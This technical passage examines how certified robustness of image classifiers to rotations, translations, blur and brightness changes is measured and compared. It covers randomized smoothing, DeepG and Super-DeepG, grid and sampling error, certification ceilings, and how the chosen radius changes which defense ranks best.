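A range with two parameters, such as contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and brightness shifts from −0.4 to 0.4, forms a rectangle. Every point in it lies on a segment from the identity parameter to some point on the boundary, so certificates at all boundary points cover the whole rectangle. A certificate at one corner covers only the segment from the identity to that corner, so certificates at all four corners cover only the rectangle's two diagonals.

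A corner is not necessarily the hardest point, either. If the contrast change comes first, then at the corner with high contrast and a negative shift, a pixel of brightness 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.72, because the two changes nearly cancel. The contrast change alone gives 1.12, and the shift alone gives 0.4. Both of these points look milder than the corner and lie in the middle of an edge, but an image may lack a certificate there while having one at the corner.

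Checking the corners of the parameter box is enough if each image's certified set is convex, since a convex set that contains all the corners contains the whole box. An ℓ2 ball centred on the identity parameter is convex, and it contains every corner if it contains the farthest one. For translations of up to 56 pixels both horizontally and vertically, each corner is 56√2, or about 79.2, pixels from the identity, so a certified radius of 80 pixels covers the square.

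General Lipschitz uses the same ĝ for every image, so an evaluator can find the boundary point where ĝ is highest and check all the images there. Korzh and colleagues found little difference in CRA between grids of 11, 41 and 101 points per axis, which they attribute to the worst values lying on the borders. With 101 points per axis, the boundary contains 400 of the 10,201 grid points for two parameters and 60,002 of the 1,030,301 for three. A separate argument is still needed to cover parameter values between grid points.

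### Accuracy at exactly one angle

Rotating every test image by exactly 45° and counting the correct labels gives ordinary accuracy at 45°. This does not establish the accuracy at 44°, and accuracy can rise and fall as the angle increases. A network could plausibly score 90% at 0°, 60% at 45° and 85% at 90°, because rotating a square image by 90° maps its pixel grid onto itself, whereas rotating it by 45° requires interpolation. The lower of the two endpoint accuracies is then 85%, but the minimum over the range is at most 60%.

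The same problem arises if a certificate covers a single parameter value but not the weaker ones. An evaluator then has to test every value. This is possible for whole-pixel translations because there are finitely many, and VeriVis, one of the baselines in *GSmooth*, works this way. If a certificate holds at 10° and 30° but fails at 20°, an evaluator who wants a monotone curve can count the image as certified only below the first failure.

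### Verifiers that fail on the smaller range

Robustness is monotone, so if no change within 8/255 alters a prediction, no change within 4/255 does either. An incomplete verifier, however, may prove robustness at 8/255 but fail to prove it at 4/255.

This cannot happen with plain interval arithmetic, because it is inclusion isotonic. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines this to mean that shrinking the input interval always produces an output interval inside the old one. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) proves the property for whole networks. Linear functions have it, as do common activation functions such as ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Combining functions with the property preserves it.

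More precise verifiers replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, chosen separately for each range. A common rule uses either y = 0 or y = z as the lower line, whichever encloses less area. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 + ReLU(z), which is always at least 0.5.

| Range of z | Lower line chosen | Lower limit on the lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.9 | y = 0 | 0.5 | certified |
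| −0.8 to 0.9 | y = z | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | not certified |

The second range lies inside the first, but the rule switches lines and the proof fails.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured a related effect in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that adjusts the slopes of its lower lines. When it cannot prove a property, it splits the problem in two by whether the input of some ReLU is positive or negative, and repeats this until every part has a proof. Each part is a smaller problem, so its bound should improve. On five networks, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the splits did not worsen the bound. A sequence contains many splits, however, and on the worst network only 72.3% of sequences had no split that worsened the bound. With Planet, an older verifier, each split leaves the new enclosure inside the old one, so the bound never gets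 worse. These figures are for ReLU splits, so they do not show how often a verifier loses a certificate when the radius shrinks.

Time limits can have the same effect. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that verifying a given network takes longer for larger perturbation bounds, so timeouts should fall mostly on the larger ranges. But this order isn't guaranteed for every image. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), a search for the largest certifiable radius calls a verifier that can return a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A proof at one radius also holds for all smaller radii, and a counterexample also holds for all larger ones, but a timeout doesn't show whether the network is robust at any radius.

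The fix is to count an input certified on a larger range as certified on every subrange, since the proof for the larger range covers the smaller one. Suppose a verifier proves 70 of 100 images for rotations within ±10° and 65 within ±20°, and four of those 65 timed out at ±10°. The corrected count at ±10° is 74. A reader with only the published totals can't make this correction, but can still use the total for the larger range as a lower bound for the smaller one. If a table gives 70% at ±10° and 73% at ±20° for the same network and images, at least 73% of the images are certifiable at ±10°.

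With randomized smoothing, this repair can make false certificates more likely. If an evaluator draws fresh noise for each of k ranges and accepts any certificate that succeeds, the chance of a false one can rise from α to kα. Computing one radius per image and using it for every range avoids the problem.

### Tables that mix classifiers

Monotone certification relates different strengths for a single classifier, so it does not constrain a table in which each column describes a different classifier. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, networks trained against stronger perturbations had higher verifiable accuracy at the smallest test radius than networks trained at that radius, but lower accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack at the same radius. If a table pairs each test radius with the network trained for it, CRA may therefore rise as the radius grows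 without any error. The same can happen when researchers choose σ separately for each radius.

The results of Korzh and colleagues also come from different classifiers. The CRA is 0.68 for contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4 alone, and 0.62 for the same factors combined with brightness shifts. Neither figure bounds the other, because the noise scale is 0.3 in one row and 0.6 in the other, and the base networks were trained on correspondingly different data. For a single classifier, the second figure would be a lower bound on the first, because the range with both transformations contains the range with contrast alone.

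### Noise that depends on the input

A small σ preserves accuracy on images near a decision boundary, while a large σ allows larger certificates elsewhere. Several methods choose σ separately for each image and use it in the usual formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the proof of this formula requires the same noise distribution at the original and perturbed inputs. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who perturbs the image also changes the classifier's noise.

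Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier labels points within distance 1 of the origin as class 1 and all others as class 0. At the point (50, 0), the certified radius keeps growing with σ, so a method that maximizes the radius picks a large σ. For σ = 50, the formula gives a radius of about 180, which covers the origin. But at the origin, the same method starts from σ = 0.25 and reduces it further, and the smoothed classifier outputs class 1. The certificate at (50, 0) is therefore false at the origin, which is well inside the stated radius.

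In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ between two inputs is enough to prevent certifying one from the other. In the worst-case analysis by Súkeník and colleagues, with p_A = 0.999, σ at the second input must be at least 95.3% of σ at the first on CIFAR-10, and at least 99.4% on ImageNet. Gaussian noise on the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 55σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. A 5% change in σ shifts the typical length by almost four standard deviations, so the two noise distributions barely overlap.

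Their remedy limits how fast σ can change. They define the certified radius as the infimum of the distances to points that the method cannot certify, so every closer point is certified. Finding this radius directly would require checking every nearby point, but at any distance only the largest and smallest possible σ matter, because values in between are easier to certify. If log σ changes by at most r per unit of distance, these extremes at distance R are σe^(rR) and σe^(−rR). The method increases R until certification fails at one of them. For the same σ and p_A at the input, the result never exceeds the ordinary radius, so any gain must come from choosing a better σ for each image. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method did better than constant noise for base σ values of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse for 0.5.

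*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) instead stores each certified region in memory and gives later inputs in that region the same label. In its experiments, regions with different labels never overlapped, so the memory never had to change a radius. Súkeník and colleagues object that this makes the classifier depend on the order in which inputs arrive. Two phones running the same network could label the same image differently if they had received different inputs before it, so a certificate issued on one phone would not hold on the other.

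*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) removes the dependence on history. One smoothed classifier selects σ from a fixed list and certifies that its choice stays the same within a radius R_σ. A second classifier uses this σ to label the image and certifies the label within a radius R_c, assuming σ stays constant. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, so R_σ = 0.8 and R_c = 1.2 give 0.8. The certified region is an ordinary ball again, so a certificate at one radius covers all smaller ones. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two steps. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier input-dependent methods by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. It needs about 60% more computation at inference than standard smoothing.

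### Ranges without the identity parameter, and full circles

Korzh and colleagues report a CRA of 0.59 for blur with kernel radii from 1 to 4. If a radius of 0 leaves the image unchanged, as it does in the work of Li and colleagues, this range excludes the identity parameter. A certificate at radius 4 then covers the whole range, so the CRA at 4 is the infimum, and it also covers the radii below 1 that the range leaves out. With two parameters, an evaluator has to check only the sides of the box farthest from the identity. For contrast factors from 1.1 to 1.4 and brightness shifts from 0.1 to 0.4, these are the sides at contrast 1.4 and brightness 0.4.

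A verifier can also certify the interval from 10° to 20° directly, without starting from 0°. Either end of the interval may then be harder to certify. The proof also doesn't cover the upright image, which the network might mislabel even if it labels every version between 10° and 20° correctly. CRA defined with a correct label on the unperturbed input counts this image as a failure, although it would be a success for a camera that is always tilted by 10° to 20°. An evaluation of such a range should state the angle at which it checks the label.

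Rotations over a full circle have no boundary, because −180° and 180° produce the same image. Suppose a certificate covers all angles from 0° to 180° but none strictly between −180° and 0°. It covers both ends of the range from −180° to 180°, but it doesn't cover a rotation of −90°, which an attacker could use. Checking the endpoints works only if the evaluator treats −180° and 180° as different parameter values and requires a certificate for every angle between 0° and each of them.

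## From a finite grid and a finite sample to a claim about a whole range

A network that correctly labels an image rotated to every whole degree from −30° to 30° has passed 61 tests, but it might still mislabel the image at 12.4°. Li and colleagues point out that grid search cannot enumerate a continuous parameter, however fine the grid. Grid search is an attack with a fixed list of attempts, so it gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A certificate must also limit what can happen between the tested values.

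### Limiting the values in between

The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant L, which here caps the rate of change per unit of the transformation parameter. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.5 at every whole degree, and the lead cannot change faster than 0.8 per degree. No angle is more than half a degree from a tested one, so the lead is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 everywhere. If the evaluator tests the same network only every second degree, an angle can be a full degree from a tested one, and the bound drops to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which is too low to certify every angle between the tested ones.

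L must be a proven upper limit. The steepest slope among the samples is not enough, because the samples can miss a narrow dip between them. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) proves that rotation and similar transformations have bounded slopes when software interpolates linearly between pixels. Its search for the worst transformation does not require a value for L, but without one, finitely many samples give no lower bound on the lead between sampled points.

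For some transformations, L may not exist over the whole range. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) verifies networks against camera movement in front of a flat surface such as a traffic sign. Each pixel's new value comes from a position in the original image, computed as a fraction whose denominator depends on the camera's pose. Where the denominator reaches zero, the pixel value can jump and no finite L holds.

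Li and colleagues apply the limit to the image rather than the network's output. Their rotation certificates require the smoothing radius at every sampled angle to exceed M, the largest ℓ2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. M also covers a continuous range, so they compute it using a finer grid between neighbouring samples and add a Lipschitz correction. On CIFAR-10, they use 556 sampled angles and 200 finer points per gap. The finer points take little computation because they require only distances between images, whereas each sampled angle may require 10,000 noisy copies. M does not depend on the classifier, so it can be computed once and reused for every model.

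### Covering the range with subintervals

Deterministic verifiers divide the range into subintervals and verify each one separately. Sixty subintervals of 1° cover the range from −30° to 30°, and because neighbours share an endpoint, they leave no gaps. If all 60 proofs succeed, the label holds at every angle. If even one fails, that subinterval may contain an angle that changes the label, so the image does not count towards the certified accuracy. With two parameters, the pieces are boxes. Translations of up to one pixel in each direction, divided into steps of 0.2 pixels, require 100 proofs per image.

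Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, tested the same images by attack and by proof. The attack tried 100 random transformations of each correctly classified image. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, it fooled the network on 10.8% of these images. Proofs certified another 87.8%, and 1.4% remained undecided. For an MNIST network with ordinary training and translations of up to two pixels in each direction, the attack succeeded on 52% and proofs certified 12%. The remaining 36% survived every attempt but had no certificate.

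### How DeepG proves one subinterval

DeepG, a tool by Balunović and colleagues, encloses all the transformed images in a region that a verifier can handle, treating each pixel separately. In their worked example, a pixel's value changes as the image rotates from 0° to 45°.

1. **Fit a line to samples.** At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. DeepG looks for the line that lies as close as possible below these points, and finds 1.07 − 0.90φ. This is not yet a valid lower limit. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, but no pixel value exceeds 1.
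2. **Bound the error between samples.** The violation is the height of the line above the true curve. Within any piece of the subinterval, it is at most its value at the centre plus L times half the width of the piece. DeepG repeatedly splits the piece with the highest bound until it knows the maximum to within a chosen tolerance. Here the tolerance is 0.02, and the maximum lies between 0.08 and 0.10.
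3. **Shift the line.** Lowering it by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which lies on or below the curve at every angle from 0 to π/4. The same procedure gives a line above the curve.
4. **Verify.** The two lines for every pixel go to a network verifier, which tries to prove that the correct class wins for every image between them.

The tolerance affects how many images can be certified. For rotations within ±2° combined with scaling within ±5%, DeepG certified 54.8% of the correctly classified images with a tolerance of 0.1 and 96.5% with 0.01, at almost the same run time. A tolerance of 0.00001 and 100 times as many samples raised this to only 98.2%, while the run time rose from 1.2 to 46.1 seconds.

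Super-DeepG, the tool that Cohen and colleagues built for runway detection, keeps this logic but removes the two slow steps. The best line below the samples must touch at least one of them, since otherwise it could move up. So Super-DeepG computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these, without a linear-programming solver. For the correction, it cuts the subinterval into N equal pieces at once instead of splitting pieces one by one. Matching DeepG's tolerance ε on a subinterval of width w requires N ≥ Lw/(2ε). With L = 29 per radian, a 1° subinterval and ε = 0.001, N is about 250. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle all pixels and pieces in parallel. Super-DeepG uses the pieces only to place the lines, and the verifier still runs once per subinterval.

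### Why more subintervals help

A straight line fits a short stretch of curve better than a long one. Where the curve is smooth, halving the subinterval reduces the curve's deviation from a line to about a quarter. For fixed N and L, it also halves the Lipschitz correction. The verifier then has to rule out errors on fewer images that no rotation produces.

Cohen and colleagues tested both tools on the first 100 images of each test set, using settings chosen to make Super-DeepG at least as precise as DeepG. Clean accuracy is the share of untransformed images that the network classifies correctly, and no certified figure can exceed it. Times are in seconds per image.

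| Dataset and range | Subintervals | Clean accuracy | DeepG certified | Super-DeepG certified | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 10 | 98% | 86% | 86% | 48.38 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 60 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 20 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | 1 | 100% | 98% | 99% | 4.25 | 0.16 |
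| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 2 | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| MNIST, shearing ±2% | 1 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 4.30 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2 | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel both ways | 100 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |

On MNIST rotations, going from 10 subintervals to 60 raised certified accuracy to the level of clean accuracy. Raising N from 250 to 25,000 or fitting the lines to more than ten samples had little effect by comparison. Super-DeepG was faster with 60 subintervals than with 10 because the 60-subinterval run used far fewer samples and pieces. The largest speedup over DeepG, a factor of 526, reflects different hardware as well as the new method, because DeepG has no GPU version and ran on a 20-core processor, while Super-DeepG ran on a GPU.

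### Split counts can decide a comparison

Cohen and colleagues warn that comparing such tools requires caution in the choice of hyperparameters, such as the number of subintervals. They compare Super-DeepG with PWL, the method from *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). PWL replaces DeepG's single line on each side of a pixel's curve with several joined segments, which enclose the curve more tightly. With 10 subintervals on MNIST rotations, PWL certifies 91% of images and Super-DeepG certifies 86%. With 60 subintervals, Super-DeepG certifies 98% and takes 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 28.3 seconds for PWL with 10. Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL and relied on its published results, so they have no PWL figure for 60 subintervals. PWL is more precise with the same number of subintervals,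 but Super-DeepG is fast enough to use more of them.

FGV uses simple interval limits and compensates with very small subintervals, but this does not always work. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, it certified 19% of images for rotations within ±10° using 100,000 subintervals, and 23% using either one million or ten million. Super-DeepG certified 65% using only 20 subintervals. But on a different CIFAR-10 network, trained specifically for FGV, FGV certified 63.2% in 1.04 seconds per image with 100,000 subintervals, and Super-DeepG certified 63.1% in 0.97 seconds with 1,600. A fair table should therefore state the number of subintervals and the training method along with the range.

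A paper should also state the denominator of its percentages. Balunović and colleagues discard misclassified images before computing theirs, so their 87.8% for DeepG on CIFAR-10 rotations is not a CRA, which is a share of all test images. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG for the same range, it certified 65 of 100 images. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly, and 65/74 is also 87.8%. Li and colleagues list DeepG at 62.5%, which equals 87.8% of the network's full test accuracy of 71.2%. A reader who compared the 87.8% directly with a CRA from another paper would overrate DeepG by more than 20 percentage points.

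### The grids behind General Lipschitz

With two parameters, General Lipschitz certificates at finitely many boundary points cover only line segments, leaving gaps between them. Korzh and colleagues saw little change in certified robust accuracy (CRA) between grids of 11, 41 and 101 points per axis.

This is evidence that no unexpectedly low values lie between the grid points, since an irregular function would probably have given different minima on different grids. The evidence is weak, though, because the grids overlap. On the contrast axis from 0.6 to 1.4, the spacings are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.008, so both finer grids contain every point of the coarsest one, including the corners. If the worst tested value is at a corner, all three grids give the same minimum regardless of the values between their points.

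A proof would need a limit on how fast ĝ, the function that bounds the damage, can change along the boundary. If ĝ rises by at most G per unit of distance and neighbouring tested points are a distance s apart, ĝ can exceed its value at the nearest tested point by at most Gs/2. An image whose certificate holds with a margin of at least Gs/2 at every tested boundary point is therefore safe over the whole boundary, and so over the whole box.

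The certificates themselves depend on a second grid. Except where a formula is available, Korzh and colleagues estimate ĝ and ξ from random samples at finitely many parameter values and interpolate between them. In their contrast-and-brightness example, coarser grids gave larger values of both. A larger ĝ errs on the safe side, but a larger ξ can err on the unsafe side. However, the difference between ξ values that enters the certificate stabilized as the grid became finer.

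Random sampling also adds error, which the paper suggests bounding with a standard inequality. Estimating a distribution function to within 0.01 everywhere, with probability at least 0.999, takes about 38,000 samples, and a precision of 0.001 takes 3.8 million. The inequality does not bound the error in the inverse of that function, which the method also uses. The error probability attached to each certificate does not include errors in ĝ and ξ. Because all images share these two functions, such an error could affect every certificate.

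### Five images out of 500

Even exact certificates describe only the images in the test set. If those images are a random sample, the standard error of a CRA p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.69 and n = 500, this is 2.1 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 73%. In the Super-DeepG table, which uses 100 images, a figure of 86% has a standard error of 3.5 points.

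For brightness shifts within ±0.4 on ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues report 0.69 for General Lipschitz and 0.68 for TSS, the method of Li and colleagues. The difference is five images, or anywhere from one to nine given rounding to two decimals. If each method had its own random sample of 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, almost three times the lead. Li and colleagues report 70.0% for TSS over this range, which is above both figures. The choice of test images, the training and the number of noise samples could all contribute to that discrepancy. General Lipschitz has a much larger lead for translations of up to 56 pixels, where it scores 0.49 and TSS scores 0.28. That difference is 105 images, or about seven standard errors even if the two samples are treated as independent.

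A paired comparison on the same images is more sensitive because images that both methods certify, or that neither does, cancel out, leaving only the disagreements. If the first method alone certifies b of the n images and the second alone certifies c, the difference in CRA is (b − c)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. The table gives three ways a five-image lead could arise. The last column is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either method.

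| Certified only by the first | Certified only by the second | Standard error of the difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 points | 0.06 |
| 15 | 10 | 1.0 points | 0.42 |
| 55 | 50 | 2.0 points | 0.70 |

Even the most favourable split falls just short of the customary 0.05 threshold. The published totals don't show which row applies, but a list of certified images for each method would, and it would take up very little space.

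### The error probability of each certificate

Certificates from randomized smoothing can also be false, each with probability at most α. With α = 0.001, 500 test images and independent noise for each image, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, and the chance of three or more is at most about 1.4%. False certificates are therefore unlikely to inflate the CRA by more than 0.4 points, which is small compared with the 2-point standard error from the choice of images.

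The 39% matters if someone needs every certificate to be right at once. Dividing α = 0.001 by the 500 images gives α = 0.000002 per image, and all 500 certificates then hold together with probability at least 0.999. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies agree, the smaller α reduces the lower bound on the top label's probability from about 0.87 to 0.85. At σ = 0.3, the radius falls from 0.34 to 0.31.

Each rotation certificate of Li and colleagues depends on votes at hundreds of sampled angles, and every angle must pass. This rule keeps the probability of a false certificate at most α, however many angles the method samples. If the smoothed classifier changes its label at some angle in the range, the nearest sampled angle must have a true radius no larger than M. A false certificate then requires an overestimate at that particular angle, which happens with probability at most α.

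### Why an estimated minimum comes out too low

Suppose a classifier's CRA over all possible images is exactly 70% at every value in the range, and an evaluator draws 500 fresh test images for each grid point. Each estimate then has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The reported infimum is the lowest of these estimates, and its expected value is about 66.7% for 11 grid points, 65.5% for 41 and 64.9% for 101. A finer grid therefore lowers the expected infimum, even though the classifier's true CRA is the same across the range.

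The bias is never upward. Let β\* be the value at which the true CRA is lowest. The smallest estimate can't exceed the estimate at β\*, which is right on average, so the expected minimum is at most the true infimum. The result is still conservative as a guarantee, but it distorts comparisons because a method tested at more parameter values, or on fewer images, looks worse than it is.

Using the same images at every parameter value removes most of the bias, because an unusually hard test set then lowers all the estimates together. The bias disappears if one edge of the range always gives the lowest count, as can happen with nested certified sets, because the minimum is then an ordinary proportion measured at one fixed parameter value. This applies to General Lipschitz unless the evaluator draws fresh noise at each parameter value, which brings back some bias.

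Another option is to find the worst parameter value on one half of the test images and measure the CRA at that value on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of the CRA at the chosen value. But if that value is not the true worst one, its CRA is higher than the infimum, so the estimate of the infimum is now biased upward. The joint CRA avoids this problem because it is a single proportion, with the usual standard error, rather than a minimum over several estimates.

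## How the choice of radius changes which defense looks best

With monotone certificates, the infimum of CRA over all radii from 0 to r is the CRA at r. Choosing a range therefore means choosing the radius at which to compare defenses, and their ranking can change at other radii if their curves of CRA against radius cross. These curves often cross in randomized smoothing. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 smoothing papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them claimed a new state of the art, but only three of the 13 improved certified accuracy at every radius.

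### Crossing curves on CIFAR-10

The same paper compares seven ways of training a network for smoothing. The simplest, Gaussian training, trains the network on noisy copies of each image. SmoothAdv adds adversarial examples, and CAT-RS uses different losses for images that are easy and hard for the network. Sun and colleagues built a method to show that a high average certified radius (ACR) can come from neglecting hard images. Their method drops the hardest training images partway through training, uses the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise patterns of the usual size that make the network misclassify images. The table gives CRA in per cent for σ = 0.5.

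| ℓ2 radius | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| 0.25 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.7 | 38.5 | 38.9 |
| 1.5 | 9.4 | 19.5 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

Each of the four methods has the highest CRA of all seven at one or more radii. Gaussian training leads the method of Sun and colleagues by 9.4 points at radius 0 but trails it by 19.6 points at radius 1.5. Some of the leads at radii in between are too small to matter. When Sun and colleagues trained their method three times, its CRA at radius 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, which is larger than SmoothAdv's lead there.

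The curves cross because different images count at different radii. For a fixed σ, an image counts at radius r only if the lower bound on its top label's vote share reaches Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.5, this threshold is 50% at radius 0, 84% at 0.5, 98% at 1.0 and 99.87% at 1.5. Gaussian training wins a bare majority on more images than the rival method, but a nearly unanimous vote on fewer. Interpolating between the rows puts the crossing near radius 0.35, where the threshold is about 76%. This agrees with the measured vote shares, where the method of Sun and colleagues does worst of all below a share of about 75%.

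In an ablation study that applies the three changes separately at σ = 0.5, only the search for harmful noise lowers accuracy at radius 0 while raising it at radius 1.5. The Gaussian baseline scores 65.7% at radius 0 and 8.3% at radius 1.5, and the search changes these figures to 63.4% and 22.1%. Dropping hard images raises both figures, to 68.4% and 13.0%, as does showing easy images more often, to 68.1% and 16.2%. All three changes together give the 59.3% and 29.0% in the table.

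The same pattern appears on ImageNet at σ = 0.5. At radius 0, Gaussian training has a certified accuracy of 57.2%, compared with 54.6% for a method called SmoothMix, but at radius 1.5 SmoothMix is ahead, with 37.8% compared with 28.6%.

### The certification ceiling

A second kind of crossing has nothing to do with how the network treats hard images. Suppose all N noisy copies of an image receive the same label. If the true vote share were p, this would happen with probability p^N. The lower confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability equals the allowed error α, which is α^(1/N). Since no vote can be better than unanimous, the largest radius that the method can certify is

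R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on the vote share is 0.999931 and the ceiling is about 3.8σ. The ceiling is proportional to σ but rises slowly with N:

| Noisy copies N | Ceiling for α = 0.001 | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10, CAT-RS with σ = 0.25 does better than Gaussian training with σ = 0.5 at radius 0.75, but worse at radius 1.0. Certified accuracy at 0.75 is 48.2% for CAT-RS and 34.0% for Gaussian training. At 1.0, it is 0.0% and 23.7%. CAT-RS cannot certify any image at 1.0 because the largest certifiable radius with σ = 0.25 is 0.95, compared with 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

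The 0.0% for CAT-RS is a correct lower bound on true robust accuracy, but it gives no information about the network, because every classifier scores 0.0% beyond the ceiling, even one that outputs the same label for every image. The figure also depends on the number of copies per image. With about 220,000 instead of 100,000, a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 would be enough to certify radius 1.0. A table would be clearer if it printed a dash in these cells, to distinguish them from cells where certification was possible and failed.

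### Different sample budgets

Papers that use the same σ can have different ceilings if they test with different numbers of copies. Jung and Szyller smooth a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, which gives a ceiling of 0.80. This doesn't affect their reported CRA, because they report it only at radius 0.25, where a vote share of 84% is enough. At radius 0.9, however, their network would score zero, while one tested with the same σ and 100,000 copies could score above zero.

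*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses far fewer noisy copies, only 200, because each one requires a run of a language model with 8 billion parameters. The models read a description of a network connection and name the type of attack, if any. The noise affects only the features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, CRA for one model stays at or above 60% up to radius 0.30 and then drops sharply near 0.46, where the formula puts the ceiling.

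The median certified radius for this model is 0.456, which equals the ceiling to three decimals. At least half of the connections that received a certificate therefore had a unanimous vote, and the number of samples limited their certified radius. On another dataset, the second model's median radius is 0.456 for σ = 0.25, 0.913 for σ = 0.5 and 1.826 for σ = 1.0. All three values equal the ceiling for their σ, so most votes were unanimous, and the medians don't show how far the certificates could extend with more samples.

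In the same intrusion-detection study, repeating the main evaluation with 1,000 copies raised CRA by 0 to 4.1 points and did not change the ranking. That test used radius 0.05, where the ceiling is irrelevant. At radius 0.5, CRA must be 0.0% with 200 copies, but 1,000 copies could certify every unanimous case.

The budget can also change a ranking well below the ceiling. At σ = 1.0 and radius 0.5, Gaussian training and the method of Sun and colleagues tie at 36.5% with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. Sun and colleagues calculate that their network's expected CRA would fall to 31.6% with a budget suited to small devices, 100 copies and α = 0.01. The smaller sample gives a looser confidence bound, so certifying radius 0.5 requires a true vote share of about 81% instead of 69%. With 100,000 copies, a share of 81% would certify a radius of nearly 0.9, and Gaussian training scores 29.4% at 0.75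 and 23.8% at 1.0. Its CRA under the small budget should therefore lie between those two figures, at least two points below that of Sun and colleagues' network.

### Smoothing scale for translation and rotation

Transformation parameters also have ceilings, measured in their own units. In 2021, Li and colleagues tested three smoothing scales (σ) for each transformation on ImageNet. For translation, σ is the scale of random shifts of the image, in pixels, while for rotation it is the scale of Gaussian noise added to the pixel values.

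| Range | σ | CRA | Accuracy on untransformed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 20 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 30 | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Translation up to 100 pixels | 40 | 55.4% | 70.0% |
| Rotation within ±30° | 0.25 | 9.8% | 55.6% |
| Rotation within ±30° | 0.5 | 30.4% | 46.2% |
| Rotation within ±30° | 1.0 | 20.0% | 32.2% |

With 100,000 copies, the classifier with σ = 20 can certify a radius of at most about 76 pixels, so its certified accuracy at 100 pixels has to be 0.0%. It labels 70.0% of untransformed images correctly, the same share as the classifier with σ = 40. For σ = 30, the maximum radius is about 114 pixels. Li and colleagues also measured this classifier slightly beyond the planned range and found 49.4% at 105 pixels and 46.8% at 110. They conclude that certified accuracy does not degrade suddenly outside the range, but it would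 be zero at 115 pixels because that exceeds the maximum radius.

A 0% result in their experiments does not always mean that the range exceeds the largest radius the method can certify. For Gaussian blur up to a squared kernel radius of 36, exponential noise with a mean of 5 gives 0.0% on ImageNet. The same noise certifies 90.4% of MNIST images over the same range, so the method can certify this range, provided both runs used the same number of samples. The 3.8σ rule does not apply to exponential noise, which has its own radius formula.

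In the rotation rows, CRA rises gradually and then falls as σ increases. A larger σ turns the same vote into a larger radius, which raises CRA at first. But it also makes the images harder to classify, and CRA can't exceed accuracy on untransformed images. About 18% of the correctly classified images are certified over the whole interval at σ = 0.25, compared with 66% at σ = 0.5 and 62% at σ = 1.0. Nearly all of the decline in CRA from 30.4% at σ = 0.5 to 20.0% at σ = 1.0 therefore comes from misclassification.

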